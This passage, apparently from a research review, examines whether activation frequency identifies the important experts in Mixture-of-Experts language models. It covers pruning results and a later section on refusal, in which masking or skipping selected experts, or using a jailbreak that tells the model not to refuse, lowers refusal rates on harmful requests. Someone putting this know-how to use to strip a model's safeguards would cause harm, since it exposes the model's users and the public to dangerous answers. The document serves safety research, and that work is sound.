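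Looking across cells recovers some of that sensitivity. The output norm had a positive d in 14 of its 15 cells, with an average of 0.065. If the cells were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times, so the norm is probably slightly informative about importance at single tokens. Activation frequency had a positive d in 10 of 15 cells, with an average of 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The audit's conclusion therefore holds best for frequency. When the router has selected two experts for the same token, knowing which one it selects more often in general is almost no help in predicting which one matters more there.

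This test could still miss rare but serious damage. Suppose ablating the higher-ranked expert adds an extra 3 nats of loss at one position in a hundred and no extra loss elsewhere. The mean difference is 0.03 nats and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so d is only 0.10, and a sample of 200 positions would contain about two of the affected positions.

A further analysis suggests why statistics from inside the layer predict so little. In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher routing weights also changed the layer's output more when ablated (correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 across the five layers). This is partly true by construction, since the routing weight multiplies the expert's output. The size of that change correlated much more weakly with its effect on the model's output scores (0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others). In OLMoE, this second correlation was strong only in the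 last layer, the one where the control passed.

### Removing most of a layer's selected experts

Engmann and colleagues attribute the success of existing pruning methods to redundancy. If nearly any expert in the earlier layers is dispensable at a given token, deleting experts by almost any rule does little harm. Their evidence is the test described earlier, in which they removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight selected experts from one layer, starting with the highest routing weight. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 positions.

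| Layer | One removed | Two | Four | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| Second | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Eighth | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Ninth | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Tenth | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Sixteenth (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing one expert from the last layer hurt performance as much as removing seven from the tenth. In the eighth layer, removing seven hurt performance slightly less than removing four. The experiment did not cover the layers between the tenth and the last, so it doesn't show where the redundancy ends.

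The averages also understate some of the damage in the earlier layers. With seven experts removed, the loss at the worst 5% of positions rose by at least 0.43 nats in the first layer and 0.71 nats in the tenth. A rise of 0.71 nats roughly halves the probability of the right token.

### Harm per use and total harm

The audit compares two experts at a token where the router has selected both, so it measures harm per use. A developer who deletes an expert loses all its uses. If Nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i processes and hᵢ is the average rise in loss each time its output is missing, then

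total harm = Nᵢ · hᵢ.

Activation frequency is proportional to Nᵢ, so it captures one of the two factors. If harm per use is unrelated to frequency, as the audit suggests, then removing an expert that the router selects ten times as often will on average cause ten times the total harm. The audit's negative result therefore gives a reason to expect frequency to be a useful guide to the total harm across a whole text.

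How useful depends on how much the two factors vary. If they are independent, the correlation between frequency and total harm, both on a logarithmic scale, is

σ_N / √(σ_N² + σ_h²),

where σ_N and σ_h are the standard deviations of the logarithms of Nᵢ and hᵢ. When the two vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. When harm per use varies three times as much as frequency, it falls to 0.32, and a ranking by frequency will misplace many experts.

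The audit can't show how much harm per use varies among rare experts, because it sampled positions at random. An expert that the router selects for 1% of tokens would appear at about two of 200 positions. An expert selected for 0.1% of tokens would be absent from more than 80% of samples of that size. Engmann and colleagues accept that their result does not refute pruning by frequency in practice, and claim only that its success doesn't come from identifying the experts that matter at individual tokens.

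*FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2026) scores each expert by its activation frequency times its mean effect per use. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before reading it, so a contribution that points the same way as the rest of the stream largely disappears. Li and Xu subtract an expert's contribution, measure how much the rescaled stream changes, square the result and average it over all tokens in the sample. Tokens for which the router doesn't select the expert count as zero, so the average equals the product of the two factors.

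They compared this score with frequency alone, deleting the same number of experts from every layer each time. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 15 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. OLMoE's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.4 before pruning. Deleting half of the experts raised it to 49.1 when they were chosen by frequency and to 32.5 when they were chosen by the combined score. When only a quarter were deleted, the combined score gave lower perplexity than frequency in just one of three models, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 (8.27 against 8.50). The effect per use therefore adds information, but mainly when pruning is heavy enough to remove experts that the model actually uses.

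These results also limit how much redundancy can explain. Deleting half of OLMoE's experts by frequency raised the loss by 1.16 nats per token, 14 times the largest average increase in the earlier layers when Engmann and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time. A layer may have much less spare capacity when every other layer has also lost half its experts than when the rest of the model is intact. The choice of rule also mattered a great deal. Li and Xu tested ten published compression methods on OLMoE at this level and found perplexities between 48 and 3,779. Plain frequency did better than nine of them.

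However, their test favors frequency, because they counted selections and measured perplexity on different parts of the same Wikipedia collection. Their results for REAP, the average-contribution score described earlier, also look unusually poor. They report 40% on the MMLU exam after using REAP to delete a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75% for the same model with the same number of experts deleted by REAP.

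### Pruning by frequency

Lasby and colleagues designed REAP to protect rarely used specialist experts and compared it with activation frequency. The first four rows of the table are their results, and the last four come from Wang, Tao and colleagues. All figures are percentages, averaged over several tests.

| Model and tests | Unpruned | Frequency, 25% deleted | REAP, 25% deleted | Frequency, 50% deleted | REAP, 50% deleted |
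|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, code | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2, code | 63.1 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 5.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 77.3 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 29.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 79.9 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 59.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 29.7 | 37.7 |
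| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 28.5 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The evidence against frequency is strongest in the two largest models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. Deleting half their experts by frequency left them almost unable to write working code, while deleting half by REAP barely affected them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two methods performed nearly equally when 25% of experts were deleted, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, frequency was clearly better on mathematics.

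Lasby and colleagues also tested EAN, which sums an expert's output norms and so depends on how often the expert is used, as frequency does and REAP does not. With half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts deleted, EAN scored 58.0% on code, compared with 1.0% for frequency and 61.9% for REAP. Most of the damage from frequency-based pruning in that model therefore came from ignoring what the experts output, rather than from counting their uses.

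*PRIME* (2026), a compression method that deletes some experts and averages others together, classes 24.5% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts as having near-zero use on its calibration text, the sample it uses to calculate its scores. This may explain why light pruning does little damage to the model. If a similar share is idle on other samples, deleting the least-used quarter of experts removes mostly idle ones, while deleting half must remove many that the model uses.

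An expert that is rarely selected on one sample of text may be selected often on another. Activation frequency can therefore be an excellent guide to which experts to remove for text like the sample, but worse than random choice for other text. Wang, Tao and colleagues counted selections on 32 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and deleted the less-used half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. The pruned model scored 87.8% on other GSM8K problems, slightly above the full model's 86.4%. On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 27.4%, down from 90.0%. When they counted selections on web text instead, the pruned model scored 24.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options, while deleting half the experts at random gave a score of 51.5%.

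He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, removed the least-used 25% of experts from two models and tested the pruned models on seven sets of arithmetic problems. The average score fell from 77.9% to 64.5% in gpt-oss-20b and from 79.7% to 69.4% in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. They conclude that rarely used experts hold indispensable knowledge.

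These two results show that deleting a quarter of the experts is harmful, but not that frequency chose the wrong quarter, because they include no comparison with another ranking or with random deletion. In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept all the experts but halved the number that the router selects per token, and the scores fell only to 70.3% and 71.6%. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts therefore did more harm than halving the selections, even though that quarter accounts for less than a quarter of selections. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because halving the selections drops the experts with the lowest router scores at each token. Still, it suggests that when the router chooses a rare expert, the others cannot easily replace it.

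### Frequency as one ingredient

Wang, Tao and colleagues found a better use for frequency than ranking experts by it. Their two methods choose a set of experts that together can stand in for the whole layer. The first, called PEEP, records each expert's average output μᵢ and looks for a set S that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · ‖μᵢ − P_S μᵢ‖².

Here P_S μᵢ is the closest match to μᵢ that a combination of the retained experts' average outputs can produce, and wᵢ is the weight for expert i. PEEP adds one expert at a time, choosing the one that reduces this error most. If two experts have nearly the same average output, keeping the second reduces the error little, so PEEP tends to drop it however often the router selects it. The second method, DCEP, also accounts for how much each expert's output varies.

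The method uses activation frequency as the weight wᵢ, so it prioritizes preserving the outputs of experts that the model uses often. The table shows average scores over all tests with and without this weighting.

| Model | Experts deleted | PEEP, equal weights | PEEP, frequency weights | DCEP, equal weights | DCEP, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 70.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
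| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 46.1 | 57.1 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25% | 43.6 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50% | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

Frequency weights added 4 to 11 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but made almost no difference in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, frequency clearly carries information about importance, and combining it with information about the experts' outputs avoids the collapse that frequency alone caused. The experiment does not explain why DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained so little.

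### Super experts

A few experts matter far more than any ordinary ranking suggests. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found them by recording the largest single entry that each expert ever output. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reached 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest reached 63.5. A "super expert" must be in the top 0.5% by this measure, reach at least a tenth of the model's maximum, and lie in one of the layers where unusually large values first appear in the residual stream.

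Su and colleagues then removed the super experts and tested each model again. The scores are percentages, averaged over nine tests for the first three models and over five harder reasoning tests for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Super experts | Score before | Score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 6.31 | 10.75 |
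| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 3.84 | 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

Removing random experts instead changed the average scores by less than 0.2 points in all four models. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with control experts from the same layers. Removing the two super experts lowered the score by 8.9 points, more than the 6.0 points lost when a standard method deleted half of all the experts. Removing only one of the two lowered the score by 5.2 points, although perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. The paper found no super experts in OLMoE. A version of the selection test adjusted for OLMoE's smaller outputs identified one candidate, but removing it had no measurable effect.

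Su and colleagues attribute the damage to disrupted attention. When no other token is relevant, attention heads often place much of their weight on an "attention sink", usually the first token of the text. The sinks depend on very large values that super experts produce at these tokens. Removing these experts changes how the heads distribute their attention across the text.

These experts need not be used frequently. They are defined by output size, and the main results don't report how often they are selected. According to a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the router gives super experts especially high scores for sink tokens, but spreads its scores more evenly over the layer's experts for other tokens. If one token in a 2,048-token text is a sink, the expert's important use involves only 0.05% of the tokens. The router may also select the expert for many ordinary tokens,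 so its overall frequency could be low, average or high without reflecting its role. He and colleagues make this distinction less clear by using "super experts" to mean experts that the router selects far more often than others.

Some direct evidence shows that frequency can miss super experts. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) lists super experts that were deleted when the researchers pruned models by frequency. In two versions of a Qwen model that broke down after losing half their experts, the researchers repeated the pruning but kept the super experts. Random deletion is also a poor baseline, because deleting half of each layer's experts at random removes at least one of Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts in seven cases out of eight.

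Engmann and colleagues' audit was very unlikely to detect a super expert. OLMoE has none, and the two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite are in layers it did not test. Even in the right layer, a random sample of 200 positions would contain few sink tokens. The audit also measured the loss only on the next token, whereas a super expert acts mainly through the attention of later tokens. Its results therefore apply to typical experts and do not rule out exceptional ones.

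### Experts removed together

All the scores so far rank experts one at a time, but pruning removes many at once. Tseng and colleagues used the pair scores described earlier to build a pruning method called HOPE. It removes the set of experts with the lowest total score, counting each expert's own score once and each pair's score twice, as in the square of a sum.

Suppose two of a layer's three experts must be removed. A and B each have a score of 4, and C has a score of 5. A and B often process the same tokens and have a pair score of 3, while the other pairs score zero. A method that ranks experts individually removes A and B, which have the lowest scores, but the total score for removing them is 4 + 4 + 2 × 3 = 14. The total for removing A and C is only 9.

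Interactions between experts matter more as more experts are removed, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, pair scores were one-third the size of single scores. If that ratio held for every set of deletions, the pair scores would together contribute about four times as much as the single scores when a layer loses 13 of its 128 experts, and about 21 times as much when it loses 64. These figures overstate the real effect, because HOPE averages each pair's score over only the tokens that use both experts, without accounting for how rare those tokens may be.

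Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with REAP, EAN, frequency and a score based on average output norms. They used three models, two calibration samples and up to six levels of pruning, for 54 conditions in total. Frequency came last in 43 of them, compared with five for REAP and one for HOPE. HOPE had the best average rank. On a demanding software-engineering test, it beat REAP in every comparison at the highest levels of pruning, by 2.8 points on average. The advantage was smaller on simple factual recall.

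HOPE differs from REAP almost entirely in its pair scores, so its lead is good evidence that an expert's importance depends on which others remain. A frequency count can't capture this dependence, because two experts that each activate on 10% of tokens have the same counts whether they always activate together or never do.

### Same frequency, different effects

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested how a model behaves when forced to use particular experts, rather than when experts are removed. Working mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, they chose a few tokens that express a concept or a function and recorded each token's top-scoring expert in every layer. The most common expert in each layer became that layer's target, and the targets together form an expert path. They then raised the target experts' router scores while the model generated text, so that the router always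 selected them, and let it choose the remaining seven experts per layer as usual. They did not edit the hidden state that each router received, so any change began with the choice and weighting of experts.

One test used the colon, whose different uses Ye and colleagues had traced through the same model. When Athmaram and colleagues forced a colon from computer code onto the path that a colon takes in clock times, the model wrote digits instead of the name of a data type. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output's characters, compared with 2% on a random path with the same boost. Forcing only the first four generated tokens onto the clock-time path raised the share to 60%, apparently because each digit makes another more likely.

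Paths for topics had weaker effects. The researchers built a path for religion from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words rose to seven times its level on a random path but stayed below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine topics, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six did not respond reliably.

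Athmaram and colleagues tested whether other experts with similar activation frequency or output norm would have the same effect. They replaced the religion experts with random experts matched on frequency, and then with random experts matched on norm. The religion path raised the probability of religious words to 3.7 times the level with the frequency-matched experts and 6.6 times the level with the norm-matched ones. Experts that activate equally often can therefore affect the output quite differently.

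The strength of the effect depended on the routing weight. An expert that naturally ranks first receives a weight of about 0.42 in this model, and the boost raised it to about 0.96. With the weight set to 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.5 times its normal level, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 9.8. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, they had no effect. In other models, the religion path raised the probability to 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the probability was only a fifth of the random level.

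Forcing an expert to a high weight shows what it can do, which may differ from what the model relies on it for. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also removed one target expert from one layer at tokens where the router had selected it without forcing, and compared this with removing a matched expert from outside the path. Over 64 prompts about religion, the probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the comparison, with a confidence interval that included zero. For clock times, the model already gave its answer a probability of 99.98%, so a drop would have been hard to see. They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert, and leave removing whole paths to future work.

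## Does activation frequency find the experts that matter for refusal?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. To find the experts responsible, researchers usually rank experts by a contrastive score and assume that the highest-ranked ones produce the refusals. The score is an expert's activation frequency on harmful requests minus its activation frequency on harmless ones.

Comparing activation frequencies finds the experts that matter for refusal only if the difference in routing comes from the harmfulness of the requests rather than their subject or style. The experts must also contribute to the refusal, and the model must refuse less reliably without them. Suppose a researcher compares requests about poisoning people with requests for recipes. An expert that handles drug names will be much more active on the requests about poison, but it would be just as active on a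 pharmacist's question about a safe dose. If the model refuses just as often without this expert, the expert is safety-associated but not safety-relevant.

Topic does seem to influence routing more than harmfulness or refusal does. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones that kept the same topic and sentence structure. They also compared a model's own refusal with a compliant answer they supplied for the same request, and compared harmless requests with and without an instruction to refuse. In all three comparisons, routing changed much less than it did between topics. If harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, a contrastive score will therefore mostly pick out experts for those topics.

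### Rankings that hold across samples

A ranking may also depend on which requests happen to be in the sample. If many of them concern fraud, experts that handle financial terms will rank high. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by drawing several samples from a pool of harmful requests, ranking the experts by activation frequency in each, and keeping only those near the top every time. With five independent samples, an expert with a 30% chance of ranking near the top in each would be kept 0.24% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would be kept 77% of the time.

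Lai and colleagues made one such list for plain harmful requests and another for jailbreaks, the same requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. They classified experts on both lists as detecting harmful content, and experts on only the plain list as candidates for controlling refusal, since jailbreaks often prevent refusal.

They then masked the control group and measured the refusal rate. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking 12 of the 6,144 experts lowered it from 93.6% to 71.6%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeekMoE 16B and Mixtral, masking between two and five experts lowered it by 20 to 22 percentage points. Without the stability check, the method chose 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and masking them lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points. This result is the closest the study comes to a control, and it suggests that masking a dozen or so frequently used experts does not always lower the refusal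 rate as much.

However, a stable ranking need not be specific to refusal. A grammar expert that activates often, for example, would easily pass the stability check. Subtracting the jailbreak list removes some of these general experts, but the method does not also subtract a list for harmless requests. Lai and colleagues observed that routing on harmless requests resembles routing on plain harmful ones, so the 12 experts may include some that activate often on any plainly worded request and less often on the unusual wording of jailbreaks.

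The counts also covered the model's responses. The model usually refuses plain harmful requests and answers jailbreaks more often, so an expert that processes phrases such as "I'm sorry" could end up in the control group even if other components determine whether the model refuses.

Masking random experts from similar layers with similar activation frequencies would help test these explanations. Lai and colleagues used random experts as a baseline only in another experiment, where they trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using an expert's output. The classifiers did better with the detection experts than with random experts from nearby positions. So the detection experts' outputs contain information about the content of a request, but the model may not use that information to refuse.

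*SAFEx* calls safety behaviour "highly concentrated" in its abstract, but Qwen3-30B-A3B kept about three-quarters of its refusals without the 12 experts. Those 12 are also a larger part of the model's activity than their share of its experts, 0.2%, suggests. If heavily used, they could account for up to 3.1% of its routing, or 12 of the 384 selections it makes per token (eight in each of 48 layers).

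Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, subtract in the opposite direction. They call an expert "safety-critical" if it is more active on successful jailbreaks than on the original requests, which the model refuses, and they train those experts so that the model refuses. Lai and colleagues also use the term "safety-critical", but their group includes experts that are more active on the refused requests.

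As a control, Liang and colleagues also trained an equal number of random experts. The model again gave few harmful answers, but it refused more harmless requests and lost some of its general ability. The drop in harmful answers alone would not have shown that the selected experts differed from random ones.

### Comparing two rankings

Siddiky and colleagues compared how well activation frequency and the gradient score described earlier find the experts that affect refusal. The gradient score measures how sensitive the loss on a prompt is to the router's vector for each expert. They calculated both scores on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in five models.

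The experts used most on harmful requests were often also the ones used most on harmless requests. Across the whole model, the top ten for each kind of request had four experts in common in Mixtral, six in DeepSeekMoE 16B and OLMoE, and seven in Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two random sets of ten would usually have none in common. Over all experts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between usage on harmful and harmless requests was between 0.007 and 0.041, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. An expert's high frequency on harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that it responds to harmfulness, because it is probably used often on harmless requests too.

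Harmful requests produced slightly more concentrated routing than harmless ones. In OLMoE, for example, about 75 fewer of the model's 1,024 experts were needed to cover 90% of the routing. But the harmful requests came from one dataset, AdvBench, and the harmless ones from another, AEGIS2.0. If the requests in AdvBench are more alike in style, they would produce more concentrated routing whether or not they were harmful.

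Because of this overlap, Siddiky and colleagues used contrastive scores for both rankings. They then blocked the highest-ranked experts and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests, labelling the responses by hand. They tested five set sizes in each model, for 25 conditions. They made the three matched comparisons described earlier: by number of experts, by share of the routing and by number in each layer. For the first two, they also blocked ten random sets in each condition.

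With equal numbers of experts, the gradient-ranked sets reduced refusals more than the activation-ranked sets in 24 of the 25 conditions, and more than the random average in all 25. The counts were the same when the sets had similar shares of the routing. The exception in both comparisons was the smallest set size in Qwen3-30B-A3B. There, with equal numbers of experts, blocking the activation-ranked experts removed four of 94 refusals, and blocking the gradient-ranked experts removed one.

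Gradient-ranked experts tend to lie deeper in the model, on average 68% of the way through the layers, compared with 51% for activation-ranked experts. Depth alone could matter, because ablation does more damage in some layers than others. When the two sets were matched for the number of experts in each layer, the gradient ranking still did better in 23 of 25 conditions and tied in the other two. The table shows this comparison at the set size where the gradient ranking had its greatest effect, which is the choice most favourable to that ranking.

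| Model | Refusals before (of 100) | Gradient-ranked experts blocked | Activation-ranked experts blocked, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58 | 49 | 54 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94 | 74 | 93 |

The contrast is sharpest in OLMoE, where blocking the gradient-ranked experts cut refusals from 34 to 9, but blocking the activation-ranked experts raised them to 44. Blocking random experts also raised OLMoE's refusals at every set size, so the rise looks like a general effect of disturbing the model. OLMoE's refusals also had more room to rise, because it initially complied with 66 of the requests, while the two Qwen models complied with only six. Even so, the gradient-ranked experts were unusual in that blocking them lowered refusals, when blocking almost any other set of OLMoE experts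 raised them.

Activation ranking sometimes did better than random selection. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, at the largest matched share of routing, refusals fell from 82 to 74 for activation-ranked experts, to an average of 77.4 for random ones, and to 59 for gradient-ranked ones.

### How much the comparison can bear

The score of 24 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 25 conditions are not independent. Each model contributes five overlapping sets, and the comparison by share of routing reuses the same gradient results. It is safest to count each model once. If the two rankings were equally good, the gradient ranking would come out ahead in all five models about once in 32 tries.

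Some of the individual differences are also small enough to be noise. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reran unmodified models on the same requests in a different order. Tiny numerical differences turned some safe responses into harmful ones and a similar number of harmful ones into safe ones. Across seven models, this affected 2% to 8% of 472 requests. At the upper end, the number of refusals in 100 responses could easily shift by two or three.

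The activation-ranked results for the two Qwen models in the table are within that range, so blocking those experts had no detectable effect. The gradient-ranked results for OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE 16B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are well outside it. This comparison is rough because Potraghloo and colleagues measured the noise on jailbreaks, where more requests are probably borderline.

Siddiky and colleagues' activation ranking compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so the study doesn't directly test raw frequency, although the overlap between the busiest experts suggests that raw frequency would be even less specific. The comparison may also have picked up other differences between the two collections of requests. The harmful requests came from AdvBench for ranking and from AEGIS2.0 for testing, so an expert that responds to AdvBench's style would rank high but have little effect in the test. This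 problem affects both rankings, but it may affect the activation ranking more. A fairer test would use harmful and harmless requests from the same collection, matched by topic.

It is also unclear why the gradient score should find experts that affect refusal, since it concerns only the prediction of the request's own words. It may find experts that strongly influence the model's predictions in general, so that blocking them changes many kinds of behaviour, including refusal. Random experts are a weak control for this, and experts whose removal raises the prediction loss by the same amount would be better.

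None of the responses to harmful requests was incoherent. The researchers also gave the models 100 harmless requests while blocking the gradient-ranked experts, and the models refused none of them and wrote no incoherent responses. Incoherence therefore does not explain the fall in refusals. But the study did not test knowledge, accuracy or reasoning. A model that had become worse at understanding requests could still write fluent answers while failing to recognise some requests as harmful.

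Blocking more experts did not always reduce refusals further. In Mixtral, blocking the second-smallest gradient-ranked set reduced refusals from 58 to 49, but blocking the largest reduced them only to 56. In Qwen1.5-MoE, refusals stopped falling after the third of the five set sizes. If each expert contributed separately to refusal, blocking larger sets should have had larger effects. But blocking an expert also changes which other experts the model uses, and some of those changes may restore refusals.

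Siddiky and colleagues noticed that models with a larger difference in routing concentration between harmful and harmless requests tended to lose a larger percentage of their refusals. The rank correlation was 0.90, with a p-value of 0.083. Percentages exaggerate the effect in OLMoE, which had few refusals to begin with. Counted individually, the lost refusals were 25 for OLMoE, 23 for DeepSeekMoE 16B, 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 9 for Mixtral, the same order as the differences in concentration. A perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120. But there are only five models, and Siddiky and colleagues looked for this relationship after seeing the results.

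The advantage of gradients may also depend on the intervention. Zhang and colleagues found that contrastive routing scores were better than gradient scores for choosing experts when the intervention changed the experts' parameters instead of blocking the experts.

### An earlier study of Mixtral

Siddiky had previously compared the two kinds of score in Mixtral alone, using only ten harmful and ten harmless requests to rank the experts. By activation frequency, 216 of the 256 experts had no clear association with either kind of request, 22 were associated with harmless requests and 18 with harmful ones. By gradient, the corresponding counts were 245, six and five. Siddiky then blocked five experts from each ranking and compared the responses to 100 harmful requests with those of the unmodified model.

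| Responses to 100 harmful requests | Activation ranking | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before blocking | 24 | 34 |
| Refusals after blocking | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from refusal to answer | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from answer to refusal | 8 | 3 |

Blocking the gradient-ranked experts removed more refusals (12 of 34, or 35%), but blocking the activation-ranked experts removed a larger share (10 of 24, or 42%). These results don't settle which ranking is better, because they come from separate runs in which the unmodified model refused a different number of times. The difference between those baselines, 10 refusals, is as large as the whole effect of blocking the activation-ranked experts.

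If every response that changed had been equally likely to change either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about once in 13 experiments, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 3 about once in 130. The result for the gradient-ranked experts is therefore better evidence of a real effect on refusal. But the study didn't block randomly chosen experts as a control, so blocking any five experts might have had a similar effect.

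More surprisingly, the blocked experts were more active on harmless requests. If the experts behind refusal are more active on harmful requests, as is usually inferred, blocking these experts should not have affected refusals. In the later study, Siddiky and colleagues blocked Mixtral experts whose gradient scores were higher on harmful requests, and refusals fell then too. The two studies used different requests, but together they suggest that the sign of a contrastive score is a poor guide to an expert's role in refusal.

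Raw gradients did not separate the two kinds of request either. The ten experts with the highest gradient scores on harmful requests and the ten with the highest on harmless requests had eight experts in common, compared with three when experts were ranked by activation frequency. Most of the experts with the highest gradient scores were in the last layers. Given this overlap, the later study's success with gradients must owe a lot to the subtraction.

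Mixtral's refusal rate also varied widely before any intervention. It was 24% and 34% in the two runs of this study, 58% in the later study and 71% in Lai and colleagues' experiment. The requests and definitions of refusal differed. Siddiky, for example, counted any response that did not meaningfully comply, which could include a failed attempt to answer. So a fall of 10 or 20 points in one study is hard to compare with a similar fall in another.

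### Refusals lost without targeting experts

Skipping experts can weaken refusal even when they aren't chosen for their connection to it. Potraghloo and colleagues studied a common way to speed up Mixture-of-Experts models, which is to skip the lowest-scoring experts among those the router selects for each token. Their main test used a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The share of requests that received a harmful answer rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while scores on the MMLU exam fell by less than two points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of harmful answers fell by 4.2 points.

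These results make controls more important for studies such as *SAFEx*. Lai and colleagues found that refusals fell by about 22 points in models including Qwen1.5-MoE after a few experts were masked, but Qwen1.5-MoE appears to lose refusals easily under a general disturbance. The conditions differ, since Lai and colleagues used plain harmful requests, on which Potraghloo and colleagues saw no net change in Qwen1.5-MoE. Even so, a fall in refusals with little change in exam scores is not enough to show that the masked experts specialised in safety.

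Part of the effect came from the size of the layer's output. The three affected models do not rescale the routing weights of the selected experts to sum to one, so dropping experts also makes the layer's output smaller. Lowering the total weight without dropping any experts increased harmful answers in all three models. Dropping experts but restoring the total weight increased harmful answers only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, refusal therefore seems to have depended more on the overall strength of the experts' contribution than on which experts were missing.

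Timing may also explain why activation frequency is a poor guide. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 responses became harmful when the model ran fewer experts, and 92 of them differed from the original response at the first generated token. Harmful answers rose by at most 0.9 points in any of the three models when the model used all its selected experts for the request and the first generated token, and fewer afterwards. SafeStart, the safeguard that Potraghloo and colleagues built on this finding, keeps all the selected experts running until the model has generated eight tokens.

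As with super experts, an average over many tokens can hide an expert that matters at one of them. Suppose an expert is active only at the last token of a 50-token request, where it contributes to refusal as the model prepares the first word of its response. Its activation frequency is 2%, well below the even share of 6.7% in Qwen1.5-MoE. If the researcher also counts a 150-token response, the frequency falls to 0.5%. It can then differ by at most half a percentage point between harmful and harmless requests, much less than a change of topic might produce in other experts. The problem may be smaller in OLMoE, where earlier tokens of the request accounted for almost all of the increase in harmful answers.

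In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) avoided much of this dilution by recording routing only at the last five tokens of each request. They compared 200 harmful requests with 200 harmless ones and found a small number of experts whose activation frequency differed greatly between the two. They then measured how strongly information from each expert's output could change whether the model refused. Experts with large frequency differences had more effect than randomly chosen ones in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. Across all experts, the correlation between frequency difference and a quick estimate of this effect ranged from −0.35 to 0.32, depending on the model and its instructions.

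Marbut and colleagues counted only the top-scoring expert in each layer, which may have made routing look more selective than it was. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects four experts, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When the researchers counted all four, usage was much more even across experts, and the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" largely disappeared.

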